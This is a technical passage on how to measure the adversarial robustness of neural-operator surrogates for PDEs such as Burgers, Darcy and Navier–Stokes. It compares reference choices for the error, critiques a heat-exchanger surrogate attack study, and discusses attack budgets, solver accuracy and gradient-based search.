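In the reported results, the mean squared error rose about 80% faster than ε on Burgers and about 50% faster on Darcy, where the curve looked roughly quadratic. A perfect surrogate could also produce a quadratic curve. If its output moves a distance proportional to ε while the reference stays fixed, the squared distance between them grows as ε². We therefore can't use these two curves to separate errors in the surrogate from changes in the correct solution.

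For Navier–Stokes, they ran the solver on the altered input itself, so this is their only direct measurement of L3. Their descriptions of the result conflict. In the results section, they wrote that the error grew about 40% more slowly than ε and that the model "showed stronger resistance to input perturbations". But in the abstract they listed Navier–Stokes among the cases where robustness degrades especially fast, and in the conclusion they called its curve seemingly cubic. Error that grows more slowly than ε can't also be cubic in ε over the same range.

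They suggested that the growth was slower either because the network was more robust on this problem or because the reference came from an exact solver. If the solver was the reason, some of the faster growth on Burgers and Darcy came from the stand-in solutions. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the problem and the type of reference changed together.

A larger collection of stored solutions doesn't help much. Sun ran attacks that aimed for the largest distance from the nearest stored solution, then measured the true L3. On Burgers at a budget of 1.0, the squared error reached 158% of its clean value with 200 stored solutions, 161% with 2,000 and 176% with 20,000. It reached 693% when the search used the solver and its gradient. On Darcy with 437 switched points, the corresponding figures were 167%, 158% and 156% with stored solutions and 1,181% with the solver.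 An input with 1,024 values can vary in so many ways that even 20,000 examples leave most altered inputs without a close neighbour. The lookup also doesn't provide the solver's derivatives.

### When the original solution is the right reference

L2 is the right quantity when the input changes but the situation it describes does not. If a sensor reads 1.1 when the true value is 1, the user still wants the solution for 1, so the prediction should be compared with G(1). Diochnos and colleagues call this the "corrupted instance" case. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes an attack that alters measurements by no more than their normal noise and makes an AI model predict false hurricanes or heat waves. A falsified reading doesn't change the real atmosphere, so the correct forecast stays the same. The heat-exchanger surrogates in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural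 Operator Digital Twins* face the same kind of threat.

However, a large L2 doesn't show that the surrogate is to blame, since the error has two parts:

F(x + δ) − G(x) = [F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)] + [G(x + δ) − G(x)]

The first bracket is the surrogate's error on the input it received. The second is the error the solver would make with the same faulty reading. In the sensor example, the solver and a perfect surrogate would both return 2.2 instead of 2, so replacing the surrogate with the solver wouldn't help. Reporting L3 alongside L2 shows whether the operator needs a better surrogate or better protection for the sensors.

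L2 is also a reasonable substitute for L3 when the solver responds weakly to every change within the budget. For the heat equation, the response depends strongly on the wavelength of the change. With a diffusion coefficient of 0.01, a wave with ten cycles per unit of length has practically vanished after one unit of time, but a wave with one cycle keeps about 67% of its height. L2 would be nearly identical to L3 for the first wave and quite different for the second. If the budget allows both waves, an attack will use whichever does more damage, so a weak response to random noise isn't enough to justify L2.

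*Neural Operator* (2021) used random noise to test Fourier neural operators trained on clean data. The noise at each grid point had a standard deviation of 10% of the largest input value.

| Problem | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Navier–Stokes | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Burgers | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Advection | 0.2% | 9.4% |

Plots for Burgers and advection show one true curve next to the predictions from both clean and noisy inputs, which suggests that the reference was the solution for the clean input. For Darcy flow the choice of reference hardly matters, because the equation smooths out the noise. Advection carries a profile along without smoothing it, so the correct solution for a noisy input contains all the noise. Even a perfect surrogate would then have an L2 error of about 10% or more against the clean solution. If that was the reference,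 the 9.4% error on advection is no evidence of fragility, even though *Neural Operator* describes the network as less robust there. If the solver recomputed the reference for the noisy input, 9.4% would be a serious error.

Training on the wrong reference solution can make a surrogate less accurate. Sun continued training surrogates on randomly altered inputs, either keeping the original solution as the target or running the solver again. On Burgers, the relative error on ordinary test inputs started at 1.8%. After 1,000 passes through the data, it was 12.9% with the original targets and 0.4% with recomputed ones. Keeping the original targets teaches the network to ignore changes that affect the solution. On Darcy flow, where Sun switched at most 5% of the grid points at random, the two methods ended at 2.7% and 2.5% after equal training time. The switches probably changed the pressure too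 little for the old targets to do much harm.

L1 may still help find inputs to examine more closely when no solver is available, because it measures how sensitive the predictions are. It can't show whether that sensitivity is a fault.

### What L3 costs

The time needed to maximise L3 depends heavily on the solver. The table gives Sun's timings in seconds per attack step. The rows cover different numbers of inputs, so the timings are best compared within a row.

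| Problem | Inputs attacked together | L1 | L2 | L3, stop-gradient | L3, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 50 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Darcy | 20 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| Navier–Stokes | 1 | 3.3 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 7.2 |

On Darcy flow, L3 takes less than twice as long as L1, because the solver only has to solve one system of linear equations. On Burgers, it takes about 76 times as long. The Burgers solver takes 1,000 time steps and the Navier–Stokes solver takes 4,000, and computing a gradient means working backwards through all of them. (L1 is slow on Navier–Stokes because the search still needs the solver to produce the network's input frames. The L2 search used approximate frames instead.)

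Working backwards also requires the results of the intermediate steps. Storing them all took about 21 gigabytes of memory for one Navier–Stokes input. Storing only some and recomputing the rest reduced memory use to about 5 gigabytes, but raised the time per attack step from 7.2 to 8.3 seconds. At 7.2 seconds per step, a 50-step attack on one input takes about six minutes.

If a solver provides no derivatives, a tester could estimate them by changing one input value at a time and rerunning the solver. On a 256 × 256 grid, this takes 131,072 solver runs per attack step. At Sun's speed of about 1.8 seconds per run, each step would take nearly three days.

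Reporting L3 takes far less computing time than maximising it, because it needs only one solver run for each altered input. For 20 Navier–Stokes inputs, that is less than a minute. A tester who only has enough computing time to search with L1 or L2 can still report L3. The result may understate the worst error, as it did on Burgers, but it won't penalise a surrogate for correctly following the solver.

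L3 can still give a false alarm if the solver is inaccurate on the altered input. This is a particular concern because maximising L3 tends to produce fine detail, which a coarse grid may not resolve well. Rerunning the solver on a finer grid for the few worst inputs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the solver.

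## A case in detail: four heat-exchanger surrogates

A study of heat-exchanger simulations illustrates what can go wrong when a tester leaves the solver out of the comparison. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (March 2026), Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues attacked four surrogates with almost the same clean error. They reported that changing a few inputs raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. However, they measured L1, which is how far the prediction moves, and not L3, which is how wrong the new prediction is. (A digital twin is a computer model that follows a real machine through live sensor readings.)

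In the simulations, a fluid flows through a heated rectangular channel. Three settings vary independently: the inlet velocity (4 to 5 metres per second), the inlet temperature (263 to 323 K) and the peak heat flux through the wall (8 to 20 kilowatts per square metre). The heat flux along the wall always follows half a sine wave, highest in the middle and zero at both ends. The surrogates receive it as 100 numbers, one for each position, plus the two inlet values, for a total of 102 inputs. They predict the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. The team also describes displaced hot spots, although none of the four outputs it evaluated is a temperature.

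The team ran a commercial solver 1,546 times, set aside 310 of the results for testing, and trained all four surrogates on the rest.

| Surrogate | Design | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | Joins the encoded inputs and location into one list, then passes it through another network | 1.34% |
| NOMAD | Multiplies the encoded inputs by the encoded location, then passes the result through another network | 1.28% |
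| S-DeepONet | A DeepONet that reads the heat-flux values one after another, from one end of the wall to the other | 1.45% |
| POD-DeepONet | A DeepONet with fixed basis functions, 32 per output, extracted from the training solutions | 1.52% |

For each test case, the attack could replace up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs. Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of the training mean, which for the inlet velocity meant between 4.25 and 4.77 m/s. The size of the change had no separate limit, so a velocity of 4.0 m/s could become 4.77 m/s. The attack searched for the most damaging replacements using differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate changes and keeps the more damaging ones. Random replacements within the same limits succeeded far less often.

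An attack counted as successful if it moved the prediction by more than a chosen threshold. The table gives the percentage of test cases on which the attack succeeded.

| Threshold | Surrogate | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | MIMONet | 55.8 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 91.7 |
| | NOMAD | 54.2 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 100 |
| | S-DeepONet | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | POD-DeepONet | 71.3 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
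| 30% | MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| | NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| | S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| | POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| 40% | MIMONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | NOMAD | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| | S-DeepONet | 0 | 77.7 | 93.5 | 99.0 |
| | POD-DeepONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest deviations were 37.0% for POD-DeepONet, 38.3% for MIMONet, 47.7% for NOMAD and 62.8% for S-DeepONet. The team divided these by the clean errors and concluded that accuracy had become 25 to 42 times worse.

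### Comparing each surrogate with itself

The fourth equation in the paper defines the quantity that the attack maximises:

deviation = ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖

This is L1 divided by the size of the original prediction. The team never ran the solver on an altered input, so a large deviation could be an error or the correct response to the altered input.

Every successful single-input attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature, as did 79% of those on S-DeepONet. Both inputs affect the real flow. For example, raising the inlet velocity from 4.0 to 4.77 m/s would raise every velocity in the channel by the same 19% if the flow kept its shape. A perfect surrogate would reproduce this rise and count as successfully attacked at a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, changing one input was enough for a successful attack on every test case for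 three of the surrogates, and on 87% of them for NOMAD.

The next table gives the average deviation in pressure and in the three velocity components, u, v and w, for the attacks that passed the 30% threshold.

| Surrogate | Inputs changed | Pressure | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1 | 72.6% | 17.3% | 15.4% | 35.0% |
| NOMAD | 1 | 71.6% | 17.3% | 15.3% | 34.9% |
| S-DeepONet | 1 | 61.2% | 14.7% | 13.3% | 45.3% |
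| POD-DeepONet | 1 | 62.7% | 16.0% | 15.0% | 46.8% |
| MIMONet | 3 | 71.6% | 19.7% | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| NOMAD | 3 | 57.5% | 21.2% | 19.0% | 37.9% |
| S-DeepONet | 3 | 51.4% | 38.2% | 36.9% | 46.3% |
| POD-DeepONet | 3 | 62.4% | 16.0% | 15.0% | 46.9% |

Changing one input moved u and v by 13% to 17%, which is no more than the real flow might change. The w component moved further, but it describes weak cross-currents, which needn't grow in proportion to the inlet velocity. The figures for MIMONet and NOMAD are also nearly identical despite their different designs, which is more likely if both follow the flow they learned than if both make the same mistake.

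Changing an inlet value also produces an ordinary operating condition, because the three settings vary independently in the training data. A test case with a new inlet velocity could itself have been in the test set. The team describes such a change as affecting fewer than 1% of the inputs, but it alters one of only three settings. The percentage is that low because the data set stores the heat flux at 100 positions, which make up 100 of the 102 inputs.

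Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) had already run the solver on more extreme conditions in *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*. Using the same kind of heat exchanger and a data set of the same size, they simulated 50 new cases with all three settings about 15% outside their training ranges. Their surrogate was also called MIMONet but combined the inputs differently. Its average error rose only from 0.95% to 1.75%, and its largest error on any case was 3.82%. They did not search for the worst case, but the result makes it doubtful that smaller changes to the inlet values cause errors of 30%.

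### A theorem about accurate surrogates

The team also offers a proof, its Theorem 9, that accurate surrogates are inevitably vulnerable. The theorem considers a surrogate whose outputs and derivatives both stay close to the solver's in a neighbourhood of some input. Let ε be the largest allowed change to an input value, s the solver's sensitivity to its most influential input, η the surrogate's approximation error and C a constant. Then some allowed change satisfies

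‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≥ εs − εCη − (terms of order ε²)

As η shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches εs, roughly how far the solver's own output moves. The team concludes that the vulnerabilities are "intrinsic consequences of faithful operator approximation". By this standard, even the perfect surrogate in the earlier G(x) = 2x example is vulnerable.

The theorem's assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion about L3. They require ‖F − G‖ to be at most η throughout the neighbourhood, so no change within it can produce an attacked error larger than η. The theorem proves that an accurate surrogate is sensitive wherever its solver is, which is what a user wants.

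Treating sensitivity as a fault can also make a poor surrogate look good. Kobayashi and colleagues added heavy noise to the inputs of several models and measured how much their errors grew. KCN's error grew by only about 1.5%, compared with 14% for MIMONet. But KCN's predictions hardly depend on the noisy inputs, and its error on clean inputs was 16.3%. The researchers warn that its apparent stability isn't evidence of robustness.

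### How an offset changes the relative error

Relative error depends on where a measurement scale puts its zero. An error of 3 degrees is 1% of 300 K, but 11% of the same temperature expressed as 27 °C. Pressure in an incompressible flow has no natural zero. *Development of methods for thermo-hydraulic simulation of nuclear reactors and similar systems* (2022) reports a constant difference between two simulated pressure fields and explains that adding the same constant everywhere removes it without affecting the precision of the results.

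Suppose that the pressure in a field typically lies 1,000 pascals (Pa) above or below its average, and that a surrogate is typically wrong by 800 Pa. The relative L2 error then depends almost entirely on the average:

| Average pressure | Relative L2 error |
|---|---|
| 0 Pa | 80% |
| 10,000 Pa | 8% |
| 100,000 Pa | 0.8% |

The heat-exchanger data resemble the last row. The training pressures run from 98,450 to 102,380 Pa, a range of 3,930 Pa. The four surrogates had clean pressure errors of 0.79% to 0.95%, which the team says it computed in the original units. On that scale, an error of 0.8% is about 800 Pa, or a fifth of the range. A surrogate that always predicted 100,415 Pa, the middle of the range, would be off by at most 2% for any pressure in the range.

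The attacked pressure deviations of 51% to 73% are very unlikely to be on the same scale. A deviation of 60% would be about 60,000 Pa, or 15 times the training range. The attack probably used the networks' internal scale, on which each output runs from −1 to 1. Converting to this scale subtracts 100,415 Pa from the pressure, which removes most of the offset. This would also explain why pressure has the smallest clean error of the four outputs but the largest attacked deviation. The team instead says that the clean error is small because the pressure field is smooth, and that the attacked deviation is large because pressure at each point depends on the whole flow.

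The paper doesn't state which scale the attacked deviations use, so the change of scale is an inference from its tables. If that inference is right, the 25- to 42-fold increases compare figures on different scales. MIMONet's training results allow a rough correction. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.012, so its typical error on the internal scale was √0.012, or about 0.11. No training value on that scale exceeds 1 in size, so the relative error was probably at least about 11%. MIMONet's largest deviation, 38.3%, would then be at most about 3.5 times its clean error.

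Even this correction doesn't reconcile all the tables. An error of 800 Pa is about 0.41 on the internal scale, which alone would raise the four-output mean squared error above 0.04. At least one of the reported figures must therefore be wrong or use a different scale.

A tester can avoid the problem by subtracting the average of the solver's field before computing its size:

‖F(x) − G(x)‖ / ‖G(x) − average of G(x)‖

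A surrogate that predicts only the correct average then has an error of 100%, whatever the offset. The choice matters little for the velocity components v and w because their training ranges are centred almost exactly on zero, so their deviations are the most reliable in the study.

### Differences between equally accurate surrogates

Comparing the surrogates with each other gives the strongest evidence of real errors. Each altered input has only one correct output, the solver's, so if all four surrogates matched it closely, a thorough search would find about the same largest deviation for each. With three inputs changed, 94.5% of attacks on S-DeepONet passed the 30% threshold, compared with 13.1% to 25.2% for the others. Unless the search repeatedly missed the worst changes for the other three, at least one surrogate must be badly wrong on some of these inputs.

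That surrogate is probably S-DeepONet. About half of its successful three-input attacks changed only heat-flux values, and these moved the prediction by 42.9% on average. POD-DeepONet practically ignores the heat flux, with derivatives of around 10⁻¹² with respect to all 100 values. Even so, its clean errors are only 1.9% for v and 1.7% for w, on test cases in which the peak heat flux varies by a factor of up to 2.5. The velocities must therefore depend very little on how strongly the whole wall is heated. It is hard to see how changing the heat flux at three positions could correctly move v by 37% and w by 46%, S-DeepONet's average deviations.

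The training data help to explain the failure, because every heat-flux profile in them is a multiple of the same curve. Changing a single value therefore produces a profile unlike any used in training. The attacks on S-DeepONet concentrated on the end of the wall that the network processes last, where the heat flux in the training data is always close to zero. Any value the attack inserted there was at least 6,285 watts per square metre, and S-DeepONet had no training examples from which to learn that such a spike should have little effect.

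The team also tested whether attacks designed for one surrogate work on another. Single-input attacks designed for S-DeepONet passed the 30% threshold on that model 83% of the time, but on the other three only 2% to 6% of the time. This would support the same conclusion, but the figures are difficult to interpret because attacks designed for MIMONet passed the threshold on MIMONet itself only 12.5% of the time, even though the team had selected them as successful.

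### Checking for unusual outputs

For every successful single-input attack, the prediction stayed within three standard deviations of the surrogates' average output on clean test cases. The team takes this to mean that a standard check would miss grossly wrong predictions.

The other explanation is that these predictions look ordinary because they are approximately correct. A setting drawn uniformly from a range never lies more than 1.73 standard deviations from its mean, so if an output rises roughly in proportion to the inlet velocity, no velocity in the training range can push the output past three standard deviations. A perfect surrogate would pass the check too, so passing doesn't show whether a prediction is right.

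When attacks changed three inputs, the check flagged every successful attack on S-DeepONet and NOMAD, 91% of those on MIMONet and 72% of those on POD-DeepONet. It therefore caught the S-DeepONet attacks most likely to have caused real errors. But the success threshold varied between entries, from 10% to 30%, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

The results for POD-DeepONet are also puzzling. Its average deviations are almost the same whether the attack changes one input or ten, as expected for a surrogate that ignores the heat flux, but the share of attacks that pass the check falls from 100% to zero.

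### What running the solver would settle

Members of the team later used the solver in a test on Burgers' equation (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*). They added a smooth bump to the starting profile, with a height of up to about 30% to 60% of the profile's typical peak, and compared the prediction with the solver's output for the altered profile. The error of an ordinary DeepONet rose from 3.27% to 12.15%, a factor of 3.7. This is a real loss of accuracy, but the problem and the allowed changes differ from those in the heat-exchanger study.

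They also wrote that in the heat-exchanger study the solver's output stays close to the original, because the solution depends continuously on the inputs. Continuity guarantees this only when the change is small enough, and it doesn't specify how small. A 19% increase in the inlet velocity could easily be too large. (Their summary of the earlier study gives clean errors below 10⁻⁵ and success rates above 98%, neither of which matches the original results.)

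For the heat exchanger, each solver run takes 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor. Rerunning all 4,960 attacks on one such machine would take five to ten months, but checking the 20 largest deviations for each surrogate could answer the main question in 80 runs, or about three to five days. If the objection is right, the solver's output will move with the predictions when an attack changes only the inlet values, and L3 will stay close to the clean error. When an attack on S-DeepONet changes only the heat flux, the solver's output should barely move, so most of the deviation should be error.

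## Which input changes the test should allow

A surrogate's error under attack is hard to interpret without the attack budget, which limits how much the input can change. On Burgers' equation, Sun attacked the same surrogate at five budgets. The smallest raised the mean squared error by about a quarter, and the largest raised it to almost seven times its clean value. A user also needs to know whether inputs changed by these amounts could occur in practice.

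### Measuring size independently of the grid

A change can be measured by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the grid points. Suppose a tester adds 0.01 to an input everywhere on a unit interval. On a grid of 1,024 points, this change has a length of 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32. On a grid of 4,096 points, the same change has a length of 0.64.

A function norm avoids this by replacing the sum with an integral. On an even grid with spacing h, this means multiplying each squared value by h:

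function norm = √( ∫ δ(s)² ds ) ≈ √( h (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) )

Both grids now allow a uniform change of up to 0.01. If the tester instead kept a Euclidean limit of 0.32 on the finer grid, the largest uniform change would fall to 0.005, and the surrogate could look more robust only because the test allowed smaller changes.

Sun defines budgets as function norms but computes them as Euclidean lengths. Dividing a budget by the square root of the number of points therefore gives the typical change at each point. This is 0.031 for both Burgers (a budget of 1.0 on 1,024 points) and Navier–Stokes (a budget of 8 on a 256 × 256 grid). The Burgers profiles run from 0 to 1, so the change is about 3% of their range.

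Even with a function norm, a finer grid can represent finer patterns. To compare results between two grids, a tester should therefore allow only patterns that both can represent.

### What each norm permits

The maximum norm limits the change at each point separately. The L2 norm, which is the function norm above, limits the total, so a search can concentrate the change in a small region. A sparse budget limits how many points can change, often without limiting how far. A smoothness-weighted norm also counts the slope δ′, for example:

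‖δ‖² = ∫ δ² ds + (1/2π)² ∫ (δ′)² ds

For a wave with k cycles, the second term is k² times the first, so fine detail uses up the budget quickly.

The table gives the greatest height each budget permits for four changes on a unit interval. Each of the three norms has a limit of 0.01, and the sparse budget covers 1% of the points.

| Change | Maximum norm | L2 norm | Smoothness-weighted norm | Sparse budget |
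|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not allowed |
| Wave with 1 cycle | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.01 | Not allowed |
| Wave with 100 cycles | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.00014 | Not allowed |
| Smooth bump, 1% of the interval wide | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0028 | Any height |

Which input changes to allow depends on the input errors a user expects. A maximum norm suits an instrument with a guaranteed accuracy, and a sparse budget, which limits how many points can change, suits a few failed sensors. The share of the map that a given number of points covers depends on the grid, so it's better to state a sparse budget as a share of the area. For example, in a Darcy test, 875 switched points cover 12% of an 85 × 85 map but only 3% of a map with twice as many points in each direction.

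Sun (2025), in *Towards Universal Solvers*, mainly used the L2 norm because it produces smoother changes, which are more plausible as starting states. Under the maximum norm, the most damaging small step moves every point up or down by the full amount allowed, which leaves a jump wherever the gradient changes sign. Under the L2 norm, the step is proportional to the gradient. An L2 budget still allows rough changes. To restrict them, Sun suggested a norm that weights frequencies differently, or a limit on the power in certain frequency bands.

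### Keeping inputs physically possible

Even a small change can produce an input that doesn't correspond to any physical system. The solver may then fail or return a solution with no practical meaning.

Permeability, for instance, must be positive. Subtracting 4 from a permeability of 3 gives -1, which would describe a material in which fluid flows from low pressure to high. Changing the logarithm of the permeability avoids this, because the permeability stays positive whatever the change.

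In the Darcy benchmark, each point must also have a permeability of exactly 3 or 12. Sun's search multiplied the gradient at each point by the available change, +9 or −9, to estimate how much a switch would raise the error. It then switched the points with the highest estimates, so the solver always received a valid two-valued map. The pattern can still be implausible, because the benchmark's maps consist of connected patches and a limit on the number of switches also allows isolated specks.

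Changes must also respect the boundary conditions. The domain in Sun's Burgers and Navier–Stokes problems is periodic, so each edge joins the opposite one. Sun checked a Navier–Stokes attack by placing copies of the field side by side and confirming that the edges matched. If a problem fixes the input's values at the boundary, the change must be zero there.

When the input is the velocity of an incompressible fluid, an arbitrary change would create fluid in some places and destroy it in others. A tester can prevent this by splitting the change into waves and removing the part of each wave's velocity that points in the direction the wave varies. The Navier–Stokes benchmark avoids the problem by using vorticity as the input. The solver derives the velocity from a stream function ψ as (∂ψ/∂y, −∂ψ/∂x), which always has zero divergence. The change in vorticity still has to average zero, because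 the average vorticity of a periodic flow is always zero.

For sensor readings, the budget can come from measured errors. If sensor i has independent errors with standard deviation σᵢ, one possible limit is

(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)² ≤ r²

If each sensor's error is measured in standard deviations, ordinary noise in 100 sensors makes the sum of squared errors about 100, so r = 10 seems a natural choice. A second limit of, say, three standard deviations per sensor would prevent an attack from putting all the error into one sensor and making it wrong by 10 standard deviations.

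### Small changes and replacement values

The heat-exchanger attacks kept each new value within the usual range but set no separate limit on the size of the change, so the largest possible change depended on the starting value. An inlet velocity of 4.51 m/s could change by at most 0.26 m/s, while one of 4.0 m/s could change by up to 0.77 m/s.

Such replacements mostly test other operating conditions. To test the effect of a slightly inaccurate velocity sensor, the tester would need to keep the changed value close to the original reading, such as within ±0.05 m/s.

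Roy and colleagues later argued that the weaknesses must be structural, because random changes of equal size almost never succeed. However, most successful single-input attacks changed one of the two inlet values. A test that picks one of the 102 inputs at random would choose an inlet value only about 2% of the time, so its changes would rarely succeed even if the surrogate were following the flow correctly. A fairer random test would vary the three physical settings equally often.

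### Plotting error against the budget

A tester can repeat the attack at several budgets and plot the largest error found at each. The curve starts at the clean error, where the budget is zero. It should never fall, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. If it dips, the search at the larger budget missed a worse input. Adesoji and Chen plotted curves of this kind, although mostly with stand-in reference solutions.

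One number to read from the curve is its slope, the rate at which error grows with the budget. If the curve is straight when both axes are logarithmic, it follows a power law:

increase in error ≈ C × budgetᵃ

The exponent a is the slope of that straight line. Doubling the budget doubles the increase if a = 1 and quadruples it if a = 2.

Sun found an approximate power law on all three benchmark problems. The table shows the average increase in mean squared error for two of them. Each exponent is calculated from its row and the row above.

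| Problem | Budget | Typical change per point | Increase in mean squared error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.000025 | |
| Burgers | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.000060 | 1.3 |
| Burgers | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000170 | 1.5 |
| Burgers | 0.75 | 0.023 | 0.000348 | 1.8 |
| Burgers | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.000607 | 1.9 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 0.031 | 0.20 | |
| Navier–Stokes | 16 | 0.063 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
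| Navier–Stokes | 32 | 0.125 | 1.13 | 1.2 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.5 |

A single exponent of about 1.5 roughly fits the Burgers curve, but the slope rises steadily from 1.3 to 1.9. A linear approximation can explain this. If e is the clean error field and H is the Jacobian of the error operator, then

‖e + Hδ‖² − ‖e‖² = 2⟨e, Hδ⟩ + ‖Hδ‖²

The first term is proportional to the budget and the second to its square, so the second overtakes the first as the budget grows. The exponent therefore rises from 1 towards 2 even when the error operator is linear, and a steepening curve of squared error is not evidence of a sudden breakdown.

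On Navier–Stokes, the exponent drops to 0.5 at the largest budget. The predicted and correct fields may already differ about as much as two such flows can, or the search may have missed inputs that cause larger errors.

The other useful number is the smallest budget at which the error passes a tolerance, which users can compare directly with the accuracy of their inputs. If a user accepts a mean squared error of up to twice the clean value, interpolating Sun's Burgers averages puts the limit at a budget of about 0.35, or a typical change of 1.1% of the profile's range. On Navier–Stokes, the error was already about four times its clean value at a budget of 8, the smallest Sun tested, so the limit is below that.

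The true limit may be lower than the measured one, because a better search could find a smaller change that exceeds the tolerance. The limit also differs between inputs. At a budget of 8, the increase on individual Navier–Stokes inputs ranged from 0.06 to 0.51.

### Why the worst inputs contain fine detail

Attacks that used the solver's output and gradient favoured high frequencies on Burgers and Navier–Stokes. To investigate why, Sun calculated which input patterns most strongly affected the surrogate, the solver and the difference between them, averaging over five Burgers inputs.

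At a viscosity of 0.01, the strongest pattern for both the surrogate and the solver was very smooth, with at least half of its energy in a single cycle across the domain. The strongest pattern for the difference between them had half its energy at frequencies above about 80 cycles. For the next three patterns, that midpoint was between 232 and 355 cycles. The surrogate had learned the solver's response to broad patterns, so most of the remaining disagreement involved fine detail.

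But these fine patterns had little effect. The strongest changed the error by only 0.037 per unit of input, while the surrogate's strongest response was 1.38. At a viscosity of 0.001, the first three error patterns were almost as smooth as the solver's, and only the fourth was much finer.

After Sun trained a Burgers surrogate on attacked inputs, later attacks used even higher frequencies. Sun's explanation is that fooling a more robust surrogate requires sharper changes. The Navier–Stokes attacks also had some large-scale structure. The average change across 1,150 inputs resembled the pattern of the force stirring the fluid.

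### Checking the solver's own error

Fine detail can also make the solver less accurate. If G* is the exact solution, then at the altered input

F − G = (F − G*) + (G* − G)

The second bracket is the solver's own error, which an attack can increase too.

The risk differs between the three benchmarks. Sun's Burgers grid can represent up to 512 cycles, but the solver's nonlinear term omits frequencies above about 341. This probably matters little, because viscosity removes such waves within a hundredth of a time unit. In the Navier–Stokes problem, the viscosity is 100 times smaller, and a wave with 20 cycles takes more than four time units to lose half its height. This gives the chaotic flow time to amplify any error in the wave.

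For Darcy flow, an attack that switches the permeability at scattered, isolated points can increase the solver's error. Between neighbouring points with permeabilities of 3 and 12, the solver uses their ordinary average, 7.5. But fluid flowing straight from one to the other passes through both materials in turn, so the effective permeability is only 4.8. In a map with large patches, this error occurs only at the edges of the patches, but an isolated switched point has it on all four sides.

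Sun doesn't report the solver's error on the attacked inputs, so we don't know how much of the disagreement it caused. A tester can estimate it as follows:

1. Transfer the altered input to a grid with twice as many points in each direction, without adding new detail.
2. Run the solver on this grid, using a shorter time step if the problem involves time.
3. Compare the two solver outputs at the points they share, and refine the grid again if they differ substantially.
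4. Report the solver's error beside the surrogate's.

Suppose the surrogate's output differs from the original solver's by 10% of the finer solution's size. If the original and finer solver runs differ by 1%, the surrogate's error against the finer solution is at least 9%, but if they differ by 8%, the error could be as low as 2%. In a chaotic flow, runs on different grids eventually diverge, so this check works only for short enough forecasts.

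A surrogate trained on a coarse solver may reproduce the solver's grid error. Comparing the surrogate with the coarse solver measures how well it imitates its training target, while comparing it with a finer-grid solution measures its physical accuracy.

### Keeping the surrogate on its training grid

These checks should use the grid the surrogate was trained on. Neural operators can often accept inputs on a finer grid without retraining (zero-shot super-resolution), but they may become less accurate.

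*Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) notes that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, errors due to the grid vanish as resolution increases. In practice, users need to tune the network carefully to limit aliasing, in which a wave too fine for the grid looks like a coarser one. For example, on a grid of eight points, a cosine with seven cycles has the same values as a cosine with one.

*The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025) tested Fourier neural operators on coarser and finer grids than those used in training. The loss hardly varied with resolution on Darcy flow, but varied by a factor of 2 on Burgers and 10 on Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes predictions also contained false high-frequency patterns that grew worse over successive time steps.

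Other designs can have the same problem. In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026), a network trained on 669 points had an error of 0.68% at that resolution, 3.15% on 1,004 points and 8.37% on 286. A masking technique meant to reduce dependence on the grid lowered the error to 1.44% on 1,004 points and 3.11% on 286. *Learned iterative networks* (2025) points out that some graph networks and transformers accept any resolution but don't converge to a single continuous operator as the grid becomes finer.

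Not all neural operators fail at new resolutions. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) describes earlier experiments on transport equations in which Fourier neural operators and DeepONets failed but convolutional neural operators succeeded. It also discusses training on several resolutions, which can help but requires some high-resolution data.

If a tester moved both the surrogate and the solver to a finer grid, the error could rise even without an attack. The tester can avoid this by refining only the solver and comparing the outputs at the surrogate's original grid points. If the surrogate will run on other grids in practice, the tester should measure its clean error on each of them before attacking it there.

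## How thoroughly the worst input was searched for

An attack returns the largest error it found within the budget. The true worst error may be larger, so a weak search makes a surrogate look more robust than it is. Only a mathematical proof can set an upper limit, so a tester who relies on attacks needs to know how thorough the search was.

### Projected gradient ascent

When gradients are available, most attacks use projected gradient ascent. (Papers usually call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, although it climbs.) It works as follows:

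1. Start from no change, or from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the input.
3. Move the change a set distance along the gradient.
4. If the change now exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed change. For an L2 budget, this means shrinking it to the maximum length. For a maximum norm, it means clipping each value separately.
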